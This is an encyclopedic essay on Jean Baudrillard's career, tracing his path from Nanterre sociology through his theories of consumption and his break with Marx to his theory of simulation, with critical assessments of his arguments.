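# Jean Baudrillard's career: from sociology at Nanterre to simulation and artificial intelligence

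## From teaching German to teaching sociology, 1929 to 1968

Jean Baudrillard (1929–2007) was a French sociologist and philosopher, best known for his theory of simulation. He argued that modern societies produce more and more events and things from models, so that the model comes before what it seems to represent. From the 1980s he applied this theory to screens, computers and artificial intelligence. In *Jean Baudrillard*, the first biography of him in English, Fantin and Nicol (2025) say that his ideas have "only become more relevant" in an age of automation and AI. Torpedo the Ark's blog post *Jean Baudrillard* (2025) quotes this judgement with approval.

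Baudrillard reached the university late, at thirty-seven. He told the British sociologist Gane (1993), in *Baudrillard Live*, that his grandparents were peasants, his parents became civil servants, and he was the first of "the tribe" to study. His widow, Marine Dupuis Baudrillard, told Fagioli in an interview that his mother worked for the post office and his father was a policeman. He came from Reims, in north-east France. Some reference works say he was born on 29 July 1929, but 27 July is better supported. It appears in Labrecque (2008), *Jean Baudrillard (1929–2007)*, and in *Jean Baudrillard*, a biographical page from the European Graduate School, where he later taught.

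### Reims, the Sorbonne and the lycées

Much of the detail about Baudrillard's student years comes from Nouvelle Ecole's *Jean Baudrillard* (2008), an article in a journal of the French New Right that should be read with some care. According to the article, he entered the lycée, or academic secondary school, on a scholarship. In 1948 he joined the preparatory class at the lycée Henri IV in Paris, which trained pupils for the entrance examination of the École normale supérieure, a small college that educated many of France's leading academics. He soon abandoned the examination and went to the country around Arles, where he worked as a farmhand and then as a mason. Labrecque also writes that he broke off his studies at the end of his adolescence, a moment Baudrillard called "Rimbaldian", after the poet Rimbaud, who gave up literature at about twenty. Baudrillard told Gane only that he did not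 get into the École normale.

Baudrillard's philosophy teacher at school in Reims, Emmanuel Peillet, introduced him to pataphysics, a parody of science that the playwright Alfred Jarry invented. Baudrillard later said it had helped him break with a false philosophical seriousness.

Back in Paris he studied German at the Sorbonne. His widow says he wanted to get away from a modest family whose mentality he disliked. He himself said he took up German to read German writers, above all Nietzsche, Schopenhauer and the poet Hölderlin. He translated some of Hölderlin's poems in the early 1950s. He read these writers without formal training in philosophy and remained suspicious of philosophers. He sat the agrégation, the competitive state examination that opened the better teaching careers, and failed it.

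Baudrillard later made much of this record. "I have always been in a virtual state of rupture," he told Gane, and he presented the missed steps as a way of keeping some freedom. In *Cool Memories II*, one of his published notebooks, he attributed his whole outlook to a peasant's laziness, though in conversation he remembered "working extremely hard at the Lycée". Fantin and Nicol, in a passage quoted by Torpedo the Ark, call his pose as a lone outsider "always characteristically ironic and performative" and point to the many collective projects he joined. They seem to be right at least about the 1960s, when he had few of the usual diplomas but found influential teachers and plenty of collaborators.

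Baudrillard taught German in schools for some years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Baudrillard* and Radical Philosophy's obituary, *Jean Baudrillard, 1929–2007*, both give 1956 as his starting year, while Labrecque gives 1960. The encyclopedia is generally the stronger authority, but it cites no record for the date. It is safe to say that he was teaching in schools by 1960 and left in 1966.

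He also worked for publishers as a reader and translator. In 1962 and 1963 he reviewed novels by Italo Calvino, William Styron and Uwe Johnson for *Les Temps modernes*, the journal of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. Gane finds a Sartrean Marxism in these reviews, along with a reading of Dostoyevsky and Nietzsche. Baudrillard remembered them as literary articles, more Sartrean than political. His translations were a larger body of work and included four books by the playwright Peter Weiss, among them *Marat/Sade* (1965) and *The Investigation* (1966). He also translated Bertolt Brecht's *Refugee Conversations* (1965) and a study of messianic revolutionary movements by the ethnologist Wilhelm Mühlmann (1968). Labrecque adds *The German Ideology* by Marx and Engels, which came out in French in 1968, only a few years before Baudrillard broke with Marx.

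France's war in Algeria had meanwhile pushed Baudrillard to the left. In 1962, the year the war ended, he founded a short-lived Franco-Chinese people's association with Félix Guattari, who later became well known for the books he wrote with Gilles Deleuze.

### What he took from Lefebvre and Barthes

Henri Lefebvre (1901–1991), who brought Baudrillard into sociology, had taken a longer route into university teaching than Baudrillard. *La sociologie nanterrienne « autour de 68 »* (Dormoy-Rajramanan, 2018), which draws on the archives of the Nanterre sociology department, describes Lefebvre, one of the department's first teachers, as a philosopher by training who had neither passed the agrégation nor attended the École normale. He had been a communist for thirty years when the party expelled him in 1958, and he began his university career only in 1961, at about sixty.

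Lefebvre's best-known work was his *Critique of Everyday Life*, whose first volume appeared in 1947. Marxists had mostly looked for alienation, the estrangement of people from their own work and lives, in the factory, but Lefebvre also looked for it at home, in leisure and in shopping, because he thought capitalism organises the hours after work too. This gave Baudrillard a subject, since if daily life matters to sociology, so do the armchairs, cars and kitchen gadgets that fill it. The engineer and social psychologist Abraham Moles drew that conclusion in *Les objets*, written with Baudrillard and other colleagues. Moles credited Lefebvre with showing how far the setting of daily life shapes society, observed that objects were gradually invading that setting, and called for a sociology of them. He also took up Baudrillard's remark that objects have a social side which develops alongside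 their function.

Baudrillard got a method for describing the social side from Roland Barthes, a literary critic whose seminar he attended at the École pratique des hautes études in Paris. According to semiology, the study of signs, a sign gets its meaning from its differences from other signs in a system. Barthes applied semiology to things other than language, such as fashion.

A sports car, one of the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates such a reading. As a machine, it carries two people from one place to another. To read it as a sign, the semiologist compares it with the other cars the buyer might have had, such as a family saloon, a van or a small second-hand model. The sports car signifies money, and perhaps youth and freedom from family duties, because the saloon in the next drive signifies something else, much as "crimson" has its particular sense because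 English also has "scarlet" and "pink". The car's physical properties do not determine this meaning. If every household on the street bought the same sports car, it would be just as fast but would no longer set its owner apart.

Marx described goods by their *use value* and their *exchange value*. A car's use value is what it is useful for, such as getting to work, and its exchange value is what it trades for, such as a year's wages. Two cars can have the same seats, speed and price and still give their owners quite different standing among the neighbours. Baudrillard's first books grew out of this difference in standing, which neither of Marx's terms covers.

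His two teachers, Lefebvre and Barthes, took opposing views of structuralism, which explained culture by systems of relations and had little room for history or deliberate action. Lefebvre was, in Gane's phrase, "very much an anti-structuralist thinker", while Barthes was then one of the school's leading figures. Baudrillard leaned towards Barthes. He told Gane that he found Barthes "more fascinating", that Barthes offered "a more virgin territory", and that everything changed from then on. The choice also left a gap in his early work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy faults that work for having no theory of people as agents who could change the system they live in, which an analysis that starts from the system of signs will tend to lack.

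### The thesis and the post at Nanterre

Baudrillard completed his thesis, *The System of Objects*, in 1966 for a "third cycle" doctorate, a shorter degree than the state doctorate normally expected of a professor. Gane dates its completion to March. The European Graduate School gives September, apparently confusing it with the month of his first university post, and Nouvelle Ecole gives 1967. Gane is the most trustworthy source here because he sent Baudrillard written questions while preparing his books on him and had received the answers by January 1990.

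The membership of the committee is less certain. Labrecque and Nouvelle Ecole both name Lefebvre, Barthes and the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, whose book with Jean-Claude Passeron on class and higher education, *The Inheritors* (1964), was then widely discussed among French students. Neither cites a university record. Both articles appeared in 2008, the year after Baudrillard's death, and they share other details, such as the Franco-Chinese association, so they may well draw on a single chronology and amount to little more than one source. Their account is still plausible, since Lefebvre directed the thesis and Labrecque says Baudrillard attended the seminars of all three men.

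In September 1966 Baudrillard became an assistant in sociology at Nanterre, a new faculty of the University of Paris on the western edge of the city. The timing helped him, because French universities were growing quickly. Student numbers rose from about 272,000 in 1960 to almost 614,000 in 1967, and the state opened Nanterre in 1964 partly to relieve the Sorbonne. Sociology was also a young discipline in French universities. It had had its own degree only since 1958, and France had some thirty university teachers in the subject. Because sociology had no agrégation, his failure in the German one put him at less of a disadvantage than it would have in an older discipline.

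The department he joined had not settled on a purpose. Planners and ministry officials wanted sociologists who could advise governments and firms, and several of the first appointments suited them. Eugène Enriquez, an assistant, came from management consulting. Alain Touraine and François Bourricaud had both passed the agrégation and studied at Harvard under Talcott Parsons, the leading American theorist of the day. Lefebvre, whom the faculty had elected in June 1965 on the fifth ballot, could pass for an expert on towns and planning, but he was also a Marxist critic of the society that the planners served. At first a small group of senior staff drew up the syllabus without the assistants.

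Gane measures Baudrillard's position against the career of the philosopher Michel Foucault, who was only three years older:

| | Foucault | Baudrillard |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Chair of philosophy, Clermont-Ferrand | Schoolteacher and reviewer |
| 1966 | Already a professor | Assistant, Nanterre |
| 1968 | Chair of philosophy, Vincennes | Assistant, Nanterre |
| 1970 | Collège de France | Maître-assistant, one step up |

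The European Graduate School lists Baudrillard as a maître-assistant from the start, but Gane's sequence of posts is more exact. Gane calls him "an outsider, a late arrival on the scene", which is plainly true compared with Foucault, who had one of the fastest careers in France. But starting at thirty-seven was not especially unusual among the Nanterre sociologists. Enriquez was thirty-four when Nanterre hired him at the same rank as Baudrillard, and Lefebvre was a good deal older than either of them when he first taught in a university.

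### Utopie and the Situationists

Lefebvre's circle also gave Baudrillard a place to publish. According to the publisher's description of Baudrillard's *Utopia Deferred*, the Utopie group began in 1966 at Lefebvre's house in the Pyrenees. The group included the architects Jean Aubert, Jean-Paul Jungmann and Antoine Stinco, the landscape architect Isabelle Auricoste, and the sociologists René Lourau, Catherine Cot and Baudrillard. Hubert Tonka edited its journal, *Utopie*, whose first issue came out in May 1967 with the subtitle "review of urban sociology".

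Paris was then expanding on an unprecedented scale under President de Gaulle's planners. Postwar Culture at Beinecke's *Utopie*, a page on Yale's collection of the group's papers, explains that the group set out to challenge this kind of modernisation and the rule of technical experts over city life. The group produced objects as well as publications, and the collection includes the catalogue of a 1968 exhibition of inflatable structures at the city's museum of modern art. Baudrillard contributed theory, in articles that Gane describes as dealing with the "ambience" of capitalist affluence and with the critique of technology. For the group, technology meant housing, equipment and planning more than computers. Its objection was political, because it held that technical solutions bring a way of life with them and that the experts who choose them are not accountable to the people who have to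 live with the results.

The tone owed something to the Situationist International, a small revolutionary group around Guy Debord. In *The Society of the Spectacle* (1967), Debord argued that people under capitalism had come to watch images of life instead of living it. The Situationists also attacked the new technical sciences, including cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Nadeau (2018) examines this critique in *L'IS et la critique de la cybernétique autour des événements de Mai*. Lefebvre had been a close friend of the Situationists from 1957 until 1961 or 1962. He called the friendship "a love story that ended badly" in an interview that Ross (1997) conducted and translated, *Henri Lefebvre on the Situationist International*.

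Baudrillard's own tie to the situationists was looser, though he liked to say that he had been a "situationist at thirty" and a "Utopian at forty". Labrecque says that he knew Raoul Vaneigem, the group's other main writer, slightly and never met Debord, which is more convincing than Nouvelle Ecole's account, which places him close to Debord. In a 1967 text, Debord mocked the Nanterre sociologists one by one, including "the pro-Chinese Baudrillard", as academics after scraps. The two also differed in theory. Fantin and Nicol explain in Torpedo the Ark's extracts that Baudrillard accepted Debord's broad picture of the spectacle but rejected its Marxist foundations as too "normative". Debord thought images falsified real life, whereas Baudrillard wanted a theory that treated them as a reality of their own, and his later work on simulation starts from this idea.

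Accounts differ on how long he stayed with *Utopie*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has his affiliation lasting only into the early 1970s. But *Utopia Deferred*, which collects everything he wrote for the journal, has the dates 1967–1978 in its subtitle. Those could be the dates of the group rather than of his contributions, but the contents also suggest that he kept writing for the journal. The reviewer for MAP Magazine found an essay in the book on pornography as an instance of hyperreal culture, a theme of his writing in the later 1970s. He very probably contributed until the journal closed in 1977 or soon after, whether or not the group still existed.

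### May 1968

The student revolt that turned into a general strike and nearly drove de Gaulle from power began partly in Baudrillard's department. The 22 March movement, which made the student Daniel Cohn-Bendit famous, started among the Nanterre sociologists. Georges Pompidou, then prime minister, later blamed the revolt on sociology, which he called an "immature" discipline with no jobs to offer. Dormoy-Rajramanan, who quotes him, also links the revolt to the state of the discipline, but less scornfully. Nobody had settled what a sociology degree was for, so teachers and students could want opposite things from it, and the quarrel over whether it should train experts or criticise society fed the revolt. Junior staff and students gained a say in the syllabus as a result, which must have suited an assistant with interests like Baudrillard's.

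He said later that he had taken part, and Nouvelle Ecole says he did so alongside Jacques Donzelot, another Nanterre sociologist. Neither account gives him a leading role. He recalled a change of scale, in which people were coming down from the transcendence of history into a kind of immanence of everyday life. The phrase is close to Lefebvre. He described the Nanterre of the sixties and seventies to Gane as "some of the best years", and the mood afterwards as mourning.

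In the same year Gallimard published his thesis as a book. He was thirty-nine.

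## The sociology of consumption and the break with Marx, 1968 to 1973

Baudrillard began *Le système des objets* (1968; English translation, *The System of Objects*, 1996) by asking whether we could classify manufactured things as we do plants and animals, complete with sudden mutations and dying species. His own classification moves from furniture and interior design to collecting, then to gadgets and robots, and finally to credit and advertising. Pawlett (2008) values the book for its worked examples, which most of the later books lack, and thinks Baudrillard approached clocks, chairs and cigarette lighters as an artist or photographer as much as a sociologist.

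### Household things as signs

Baudrillard's main example comes from Georges Perec's novel *Things* (1965), which opens with a slow tour of an imagined flat, with its black leather couch, nautical chart and jade ashtrays. In "Towards a Definition of Consumption", the conclusion to his own book, Baudrillard compared this flat with the interiors in Balzac, where the furniture bears the marks of the people who live with it. Nothing in Perec's flat has a history. The pieces refer to styles, such as Oriental or Early American, and get their meaning from how they are combined. Baudrillard based his definition of consumption on this contrast: "To become an object of consumption, an object must first become a sign." By this definition, a feudal lord who gave lavish feasts was not consuming.

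Wedding rings show the change in a single object. A ring that someone wears for life belongs to one marriage and can't be replaced. Baudrillard noted that married couples in the United States were being advised to get new rings every year. A ring replaced each year displays the idea of a marriage, which another ring can display just as well.

Baudrillard thought people never have enough because they buy things as signs. If they bought things to meet needs, they would eventually stop. But a sign gives them only the idea of a shared life or an adventure, so they still want the same thing after the purchase and buy something else. The reasoning is neat, but his evidence is mostly one novel and the remark that everybody knows people want more.

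### Automatism, gadgets and robots

*Technical Connotation*, a chapter of the same book, contains Baudrillard's first sustained writing on machines. He took his opening example from Gilbert Simondon, a philosopher of technology. Early motorists started the engine by turning a handle, while later cars used a battery. The change made the car more complicated and dependent on an outside source of power, yet everyone saw it as progress. Baudrillard concluded that automating any machine requires fixing its function, which makes it more fragile and harder to improve. He argued that an advanced machine keeps "a certain margin of indeterminacy", so that it can respond to information from outside, and needs a person to organise and interpret its work. He thought people still prefer automatic machines because they see an image of their own independence in a thing that works by itself.

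The electric starter is a weaker example than he suggested. Cranking an engine was heavy work and could break an arm, so the starter did more than satisfy a wish. His argument works better for gadgets. A solar-powered opener for boiled eggs solves no problem that anyone had, but it supports the belief that every need has a mechanical answer. Two years later Baudrillard called the gadget "the emblem of post-industrial society", a line that Merrin (2014) uses to open an essay on digital media.

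The robot is the extreme form of the same wish. Baudrillard said it was the only super-object science fiction had ever invented, and that it was always a slave. It resembles its owner closely enough to flatter him, but its metal body and jerky gestures show that it is a thing. A robot that moved as fluidly as a human would make people anxious. Robots in stories revolt because slaves may revolt, and Baudrillard gave the revolt a Freudian meaning, in which people have projected their own sexuality into a sexless servant and fear its return. This seems hard to test, and the argument hardly needs it, because an owner has reason to fear a powerful servant whatever it symbolises. Baudrillard was describing the wishes of 1968, and he wrote that science fiction has "absolutely no prophetic value".

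He also thought these wishes were holding technology back. The American critic Lewis Mumford had blamed commerce, which earns more from new styling than from new inventions. Baudrillard agreed but did not blame only manufacturers. He argued that drivers want a car that feels like a second house, even if a different design would travel better. He now had to explain why buyers cooperate so readily with a system that sells them styling such as fins and chrome.

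### Consumption as work

*The Consumer Society* (1970) disputes the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's account of consumer demand. Galbraith had argued that large firms cannot leave demand to chance, so they use advertising to create the needs that their products then satisfy. Baudrillard agreed that the sovereign consumer is a myth, but he objected that Galbraith's account depends on a distinction between real and artificial needs that consumers cannot feel. Someone who enjoys television experiences it as freedom, he argued, and only a moralising intellectual calls it alienation. He also pointed out that advertisements constantly fail, as buyers ignore them or choose something else.

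Baudrillard argued instead that "the system of needs is the product of the system of production." Firms cannot reliably make people want a particular washing machine, but the economy as a whole produces a general readiness to want things, which he called consumption power, by analogy with labour power. A factory owner hires hours of work that any trained person could supply, and a mass market likewise depends on buyers whose wants can shift from one product to another. He placed needs last in a historical series, after machines, capital and wage labour.

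Baudrillard's best example was credit, because a family that buys a car in instalments has to budget, plan ahead and keep earning. He compared this with the nineteenth century's long effort to train country people for factory work, and concluded that consumption is a kind of labour too. Its discipline works partly through status. He described a commercial traveller who lost his job after buying the same Mercedes as his boss. A tribunal awarded the man compensation, but the employer did not take him back. If people need to mark their difference from others, no purchase can satisfy that need permanently, because the others keep buying too.

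Consumption also controls people by separating them. Workers with the same employer discover that they share a grievance, but television viewers who all dislike advertising watch separately and do nothing. Baudrillard asked, "Can one imagine car drivers organizing against road tax?" French drivers did something very close to this in 2018, when the *gilets jaunes* movement began as a protest against fuel taxes, so he overestimated how isolated consumers are.

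At the end of the book, Baudrillard argued that denouncing consumer society had become part of its mythology, and he included the rebels of May 1968 in this charge. Yet he also looked forward to "violent irruptions" as unforeseeable and as certain as that May. This was difficult to reconcile with his argument, because if praise and protest both belonged to the system, he needed something outside it. An earlier chapter had described one possible example, the potlatch, a ceremony in which the Kwakiutl of Canada's Pacific coast gave away or destroyed blankets, canoes and engraved coppers. The ceremony held their society together, though an economist would call it waste.

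### Four logics and one pen

*For a Critique of the Political Economy of the Sign* (1972; English translation 1981) places this idea in a general scheme. In the chapter *For a General Theory*, Baudrillard distinguishes four logics that can govern an object, each with its own principle. The same object, such as a fountain pen, can pass through all four. Three of the logics are kinds of value: Marx's use value and exchange value, and Baudrillard's own sign value.

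| Logic | Principle | The pen |
|---|---|---|
| Use value | Utility | It writes |
| Exchange value | Equivalence | It trades for the price of a good dinner |
| Sign value | Difference | At a meeting it sets its owner apart from colleagues with ballpoints |
| Symbolic exchange | Ambivalence | A mother gave it to her daughter when she left home |

If the daughter loses the pen, an identical one from the shop will write as well, cost as much and impress the same colleagues, but it will not be the pen her mother gave her. Such a tie is "ambivalent" because the gift expresses affection and also puts the daughter under an obligation, and no price measures either. Baudrillard therefore insisted that, strictly, there is no symbolic value, only symbolic exchange.

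He reached this view after his first equation failed. He had proposed that sign value stands to symbolic exchange as exchange value stands to use value, since in each pair something abstract has replaced something concrete. If the four terms formed one system, he reasoned, sign value should also stand to exchange value as symbolic exchange stands to use value. But symbolic exchange and use value are not related in this way, because a pen given as a gift stops being a gift when it is treated only as a writing tool. He therefore dropped symbolic exchange from the equation and split the sign into the two parts that linguists recognise, the signifier (the word "pen") and the signified (the idea of a pen). In the new version, exchange value is to use value as the signifier is to the signified. He grouped these four terms as "general political economy" and opposed symbolic exchange to all of them.

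Baudrillard saw the pairing of goods with signs as more than an analogy. In *The Political Economy of the Sign*, another chapter of the book, he defined consumption as the stage at which industry produces commodities directly as signs and produces culture directly as commodities. For example, manufacturers design prestige into a luxury pen before anyone buys it.

### Why use value gives no way out

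Baudrillard broke with Marx by putting use value on the same side of the new equation as the market. For Marx, the use values of goods such as cotton and lard are concrete and cannot be compared. Only exchange makes them equivalent, and only exchange value carries the illusion he called commodity fetishism, in which relations between people look like properties of things. On this view, a socialist could hope to abolish the market and keep the useful goods.

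In *Beyond Use Value*, Baudrillard argued that before two things can have a price, people must already regard both as useful articles that serve some need. Usefulness then works as a common denominator, whatever the thing is and whoever uses it. A gift is the exception, because the bond between giver and receiver makes it unique. Just as workers are treated as quantities of labour in the labour market, people are treated as bearers of needs when goods are defined by their usefulness. Baudrillard held that this "individual with needs" took shape historically together with the market. He also argued that use value helps justify the market. Incomes are unequal, but everyone has needs, so an economy that claims to serve needs appears to serve everyone.

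He tested the argument on Robinson Crusoe. Marx had written that Crusoe's relations with the things he made on his island were perfectly clear, even to an economist whose name Baudrillard jokingly replaced with his own. Baudrillard answered that Crusoe, alone with his tools and his wants, is the market ideal of a human being. He also asked why Friday was there if everything on the island was so transparent.

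Baudrillard made this argument in a weaker and a stronger form. In 1970 he wrote that he did not deny that needs and natural utility existed, only that they explained consumption. In *The Mirror of Production* (1973), in a passage included in For Work / Against Work's *Baudrillard Citations*, he wrote that need and use value "do not exist" except as concepts that the system of exchange value produces. The stronger form goes too far, since hunger plainly existed before markets. A more defensible version is that the general category of need, which treats hunger and the wish for a second car as different only in degree, has a history and suits those who sell things.

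### The mirror of production

Douglas Kellner, the American philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Baudrillard, connects the break with Marxism to the aftermath of 1968. The French Communist Party had failed to support the radical movements, and Baudrillard, like many on the left, was bitter about it. He also found the official Marxism of theorists like Louis Althusser dogmatic, and came to believe that the party's caution had roots in Marxism itself. This background explains the tone of *The Mirror of Production* (1973) better than its argument, because Baudrillard had already taken the decisive step, attacking use value, in *For a Critique of the Political Economy of the Sign* (1972), which still proposed "beginning from and going beyond Marxist analysis".

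By 1973 Baudrillard had broken with Marx. In the chapter *Marxist Anthropology and the Domination of Nature*, he credited Marx with showing that private property, competition and the market are historical, not natural. But he argued that Marx left two beliefs unchallenged, that products exist to satisfy needs and that nature exists for labour to transform. Telos Press, the book's English-language publisher, summarises this point in its commentary by saying that Marx criticised the market from the standpoint of labour. Capitalists want production to grow and Marxists want to free it from the capitalists, but both see the truth about human beings reflected in production, which is why the book is called *The Mirror of Production*.

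Baudrillard argued that the same belief distorts the Marxist view of other societies. Marx wrote that the "savage" must wrestle with nature to satisfy his wants, as civilised man must under every mode of production. Baudrillard replied that scarcity arises with the market economy. He cited a 1968 article by the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who held that hunter-gatherers wanted little, met their wants with modest effort and so lived in the first affluent society. A Marxist who studies a people who exchange elaborate ritual gifts will ask who produces the surplus and who controls it. The answers may be accurate, but the Marxist has assumed that these people have an economy distinct from their rituals and kinship instead of finding out whether they do.

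One of Baudrillard's supporting arguments is weak. Marx thought that a society could understand earlier ones once it had learned to criticise itself. Baudrillard used this idea to argue that Marx wrote too early to understand capitalism fully, because it had not yet spread into every part of life. But this gives the France of 1973 the same privileged view of history that Baudrillard denied Marx.

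Baudrillard's alternative, symbolic exchange, draws on two French writers. The anthropologist Marcel Mauss had shown in *The Gift* (1925) that people in many societies are obliged to give, to accept and to give back, so that presents create alliances and debts of honour. Georges Bataille, an essayist and novelist, treated spending as more basic than saving, and his model was the sun, which gives out energy and gets nothing back. Baudrillard took from Mauss the obligation that ties people together and from Bataille the idea that loss can matter more than gain. In symbolic exchange, things that keep changing hands never build up a value that anyone can keep. They become property, merchandise or marks of rank only when they stop circulating.

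### Kellner's objections

Kellner grants that Baudrillard was attacking Marx from the left, for not being radical enough, but objects that these books lack a theory of agency and any account of class revolt, organisation or strategy. Baudrillard calls consumption an active manipulation of signs, but the consumer only arranges signs that others have made.

*The Consumer Society* partly answers Kellner's objection. Baudrillard compared consumers with the unorganised workers of the early nineteenth century, who did organise later, and he mentioned strikes by American housewives. He even asked who should own the "means of consumption". But the objection stands, because he never followed up these hints and his next book made it harder to do so. If the individual is a product of the market, it is difficult to say who would choose to give instead of sell.

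Kellner's other main criticism concerns Baudrillard's picture of earlier societies. He thinks that Baudrillard, following Bataille, treats festivity, sacrifice and waste as true human nature, and work and thrift as violations of it. That would be an embarrassing position for someone who had just attacked Marx for believing in natural needs. The same suspicion appeared as early as 1977, when Robert Hefner titled his review "Baudrillard's Noble Anthropology" (listed in Yeghiayan's *Reviews of Jean Baudrillard's Le Miroir de la production*), apparently with the noble savage in mind.

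Baudrillard was wary of such appeals to nature. He called the Crusoe story a version of the earthly paradise, and warned that anyone who appeals to nature is already thinking in terms of dominating it. He also did not confine symbolic exchange to the past, since people still give presents and hold festivals. Yet he wrote that all societies have always wasted, because people feel alive only when they spend what they do not need, which is itself a claim about human nature.

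The potlatch raises a problem that these replies do not address. By Baudrillard's own account, the Kwakiutl destroyed their blankets and coppers "to 'maintain their rank'". That looks very much like sign value, as when someone buys a Mercedes for status. He answered that the old squandering had a collective meaning that modern display has lost. But the Kwakiutl had hereditary nobles and slaves, and a burnt canoe presumably meant different things to each.

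## The theory of simulation and its reception, from 1976

In *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976), Baudrillard took a harder view of earlier societies than he had before. He wrote that signs are certain in a feudal or caste society. Custom and law settle who may display what, and anyone who mixes the signs commits a serious offence. He warned readers who dreamed of such a world that it was "a brutal hierarchy". He also changed his mind about gifts, which he had treated as the opposite of buying and selling. He now argued that a gift nobody can return gives the giver power, and that only a return gift removes that power. In his account, employers give people work, wages make the arrangement look like a fair exchange, and workers have nothing to give back that would cancel the debt.

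Baudrillard set out the theory that made his name in the second chapter, "The Order of Simulacra", which begins at the point where signs lose their old certainty. Mike and Nicholas Gane, who introduced the 2017 English edition, complain that many critics seem to have read little beyond this chapter, and they would like more attention for the pages on labour and money.

### Automata, robots and codes

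Baudrillard called copies and images simulacra, and he divided those made since the Renaissance into three orders. The first, the counterfeit, prevailed until the Industrial Revolution. The second, mass production, prevailed in the industrial age, and the third, simulation from a code, prevailed in his own time.

Baudrillard argued that counterfeiting began when the middle class ended the nobility's exclusive control over the marks of rank. His favourite example was stucco, a plaster that Baroque builders used to imitate velvet curtains, wooden cornices and human flesh. He compared these builders with Camille Renault, an old cook in the Ardennes who had remade his surroundings in reinforced concrete, including an orchestra with violins and sheep covered in real wool. He thought a counterfeit needs an original, because its interest lies in comparing the two.

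The automaton, an eighteenth-century clockwork figure, worked in the same way. It played draughts and moved in polite society, and people wondered what a living person had that it lacked. Baudrillard described one so lifelike that the illusionist who showed it on stage copied its jerky movements so that the audience could still tell which was which. For Baudrillard, a robot raises no such question, because people care only whether it can do a human's job and "its only truth is its mechanical efficiency".

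In 1968 Baudrillard had written that a robot would make people anxious if it seemed too human. He now associated that anxiety with the automaton and defined the robot only by its labour. The later account fits real factories better, since most industrial machines look nothing like people.

Baudrillard placed robots in the age of serial production. When two identical cars leave an assembly line, neither is the original of the other. He took this point from the German critic Walter Benjamin, who had argued that mechanical reproduction changes the status of works of art. Baudrillard extended it from film and photography to all industrial products.

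Simulation begins when makers design things from the start as variations on a model. A car manufacturer might develop one chassis and derive a saloon, an estate and a sports car from it. The buyer then chooses among differences that the firm planned. Baudrillard's own examples were binary digits and the genetic code, in which the instructions exist before the organism. He thought governments were starting to work this way too. They would predict what people might do and programme the choices, instead of leading society towards a goal such as progress. The clone, to which he gave a chapter in 1981, would fit as a third figure after the automaton and the robot, though he did not name a third himself.

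Baudrillard's genetic example is weak. He accused the biologist Jacques Monod of presenting a social programme as a fact of nature, yet he also said that simulation reached its completed form in the genetic code. If biologists had merely projected a social ideal onto molecules, the genetic code would be poor evidence that codes now govern society. He partly admitted the difficulty when he wrote that it remained to be seen whether DNA "is itself a myth".

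### The quarrel with Foucault

In 1977 Baudrillard damaged his prospects in Paris by publishing *Forget Foucault*, a small book he had written as a long review of Michel Foucault's work for the journal *Critique*. It argued that Foucault could describe power so completely only because that kind of power was already passing away. Gane recounts that the text went to Foucault for a possible response, and that Baudrillard published it as a book after a long delay. Foucault reportedly said, "I would have more problems remembering… Baudrillard."

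By then, Foucault had growing influence over academic appointments and reputations. Gane thinks the book "almost certainly" led to Baudrillard's exclusion from the circles that Foucault favoured. Baudrillard's move away from anything sociologists would recognise as research probably contributed too. In 1977 he attacked the new Pompidou arts centre, and in 1978 he defended the right of the "silent" masses to ignore those who wanted to educate or organise them. *Seduction* (1979), in which he preferred appearances and ritual games to production, angered many feminists.

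### The map and the theme park

Baudrillard opens *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981) with a quotation he falsely attributes to Ecclesiastes. He then retells a fable by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, in which an empire's cartographers draw a map so detailed that it covers the whole territory. As the empire declines, the map falls to pieces, and a few shreds survive in the deserts.

Baudrillard first reversed the fable. Today, he wrote, the map comes before the territory, and shreds of the territory are rotting across the map. He called these remains "the desert of the real itself". He then said that even the reversed fable was useless, because it still assumes that we can tell a map from a territory, and in a simulation that difference has disappeared. He defined simulation as "the generation by models of a real without origin or reality", and called the result the hyperreal.

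One of Baudrillard's examples was the Tasaday, a small group in the Philippine jungle who had supposedly lived for eight centuries without outside contact. In 1971 the government closed off their forest to protect them. Baudrillard argued that they would from then on live as a model of untouched people, in a wilderness that officials and scientists had set aside for the purpose. He said much the same of the painted cave at Lascaux, where visitors could see only an exact replica 500 metres from the original. In his view, the replica made the original artificial too.

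Raffel (2004) complains in *Baudrillard on Simulations* that commentators, including Kellner, have not clearly explained what a simulation is. The complaint seems fair. Kellner describes simulation mainly as the way television, computers and virtual reality represent the world, but Baudrillard's examples include a closed forest and a replica cave, neither of which involves a screen.

Baudrillard also listed four phases through which an image can pass. His example was the religious icon:

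| What the image does | The icon | Baudrillard's term |
|---|---|---|
| Reflects a deeper reality | It shows worshippers a God who exists | Sacrament |
| Masks and distorts that reality | It gives them a false idea of God | Maleficence |
| Masks the absence of a reality | It keeps them from noticing that there is no God | Sorcery |
| Has no relation to any reality | Icons refer only to other icons | Simulation |

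Baudrillard claimed that the iconoclasts smashed images because they feared there was no God behind them. He said they would have had no reason to destroy images that they thought merely distorted God. This is poor history, because a believer who thinks an image insults God has good reason to break it.

The phases are more useful for understanding Disneyland. The French scholar Louis Marin had read the park as a flattering summary of American values, which makes it an image that distorts a reality. Baudrillard accepted this but thought it missed the park's main effect. Because Disneyland is so plainly a fantasy, visitors assume that they return to the real world when they leave. He argued that Los Angeles and the country around it were no longer real either, and that the park hid this. He also thought the park looked childish so that adults would believe childishness was confined to it. He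 made a similar argument about Watergate, where the outrage over one president's crimes suggested that politics was normally clean.

His essay also repeats a false story that Walt Disney was frozen so that he could be revived. Disney's family had him cremated in 1966.

### What would count against it

The theory has a modest form and an extreme one. In the modest form, people increasingly start from a model, such as a forecast or a television format, and arrange events to fit it. This is often true, but events sometimes depart from the models, so evidence can count against the claim. In a 1989 essay, Baudrillard took the Berlin Wall as a sign that the Cold War had frozen history and that nothing more could happen. The Wall fell shortly afterwards. He replied that the upheavals of 1989 to 1991 were only "weak events", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Jean Baudrillard*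 records his later, grudging concession that the fall signified something like "an enormous repentance on the part of history".

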